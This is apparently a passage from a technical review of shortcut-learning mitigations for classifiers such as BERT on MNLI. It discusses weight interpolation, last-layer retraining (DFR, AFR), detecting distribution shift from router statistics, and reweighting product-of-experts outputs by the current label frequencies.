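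Their experiments cover only image classification, and they do not interpolate between an ordinary model and a debiased one, which could be harder. Interpolation works when accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) studied models trained on images with planted cues and found that fine-tuning could create a region of high loss on this line, especially with a large learning rate or a cue that always matched the label. The paper conjectures that when no straight line of low loss joins two models, even after their weights are rearranged in equivalent ways, the models rely on different features. A baseline that uses a shortcut and a debiased model that ignores it could be such a pair.

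A team can check this with little compute by evaluating a few values of α on both test sets. The averaged model should do at least as well as choosing between the two models at random in the same proportions. If it does worse, the team can average the two models' outputs instead, though this means running both.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer turns its internal features into a score for each label. Last-layer retraining keeps the features from ordinary training and fits a new last layer on held-out data. For BERT with three labels, this layer has only about 2,300 weights, so a sweep over debiasing strengths takes far less compute than retraining the whole model. A team can also refit the layer later, when it has examples from a new site.

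Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses equal numbers of examples from each group. Fazla and Hashemi report that DFR had a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% and an average accuracy of 96.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 81.2% and 98.0% for their own baseline. On UrbanCars, the corresponding figures were 77.5% and 81.0% for DFR, and 66.0% and 83.3% for the baseline. The Waterbirds figures for DFR come from earlier work, so part of the difference may reflect other training choices.

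Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) fits the last layer without group labels. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γ · p_y), where p_y is the original model's probability for the correct label, and also balances the classes. At γ = 0, only the class balancing remains. At γ = 4, an example with p_y = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p_y = 0.9, and at γ = 10 about 3,000 times as much. Because AFR refits only the last layer, trying many values of γ takes little compute, but choosing among the results still requires suitable selection data.

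Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining had seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both training and retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced across groups than the original training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had correlations above 0.9 with that of a whole model trained at the same ratio.

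On MNLI with its usual group proportions, ordinary training gave higher worst-group accuracy than any form of retraining tested. Worst-group accuracy on MNLI also fell as the groups approached equal size, so full balance is not always best. Retraining cannot help if the network has not learned the genuine features, because it can only change how much each existing feature counts.

Interpolation is safer for the last layer than for a whole network. The scores are a linear function of the last layer's weights, so averaging an ordinary last layer and a retrained one gives exactly the average of their scores. A team could store both layers and adjust the mixing weight α after release, with no risk of a high-loss region between them. The CLIP results suggest that choosing α may still involve a trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and robustness.

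### Adjusting to the current mix of cases

A setting that can change after training is most useful if the team can tell when to change it. Honda and colleagues propose measuring how often the router sends different inputs in a batch to the same experts, which requires no labels. The value rose from 0.02 on ordinary MNLI data to 0.63 on HANS, and from 0.003 on QQP to 0.33 on PAWS. The team could therefore switch from the router's weights to the pessimistic rule when the value rises by a large amount.

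The signal is less reliable when the shift is subtle. On FEVER it fell instead of rising, from 0.14 on ordinary data to 0.08 on Symmetric v1. Honda and colleagues give no threshold for switching. They measured the signal on whole shifted datasets, but in a real stream only 5% of cases might be shifted. For each input, the calculation ignores the eight closest matches in the batch, so one or two shifted cases in a batch of 32 would probably barely change the signal.

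Looking at inputs one at a time may not help either. The team needs some labeled cases, as it does when estimating the shifted share, because counting the pairs with high word overlap is not enough.

When a main model has been trained with product of experts, multiplying its probabilities by those of a bias-only model puts the shortcut back. Utama and colleagues tried this with the original bias-only model. In-distribution accuracy returned to the baseline's level, but performance on HANS became poor again.

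A team could instead use the label frequencies it currently observes for that cue:

p_new(y) ∝ p_main(y) · b_new(y)

Suppose the main model gives non-entailment a probability of 60% on a pair with complete word overlap. In the MNLI training data, about 11% of such pairs are non-entailed, so the formula gives entailment a probability of 84%. If half of them are non-entailed, as in HANS, the probability of non-entailment stays at 60%. The prediction switches from entailment to non-entailment when the non-entailed share passes 40%. Labeling 200 recent high-overlap pairs would estimate a share near 40% with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

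This calculation makes the same independence assumption as product of experts and needs accurate probabilities from the main model. It works only for a known cue, and the team must take new samples as the mix changes. An application exposed to attacks still needs a setting that stays robust without adjustment.
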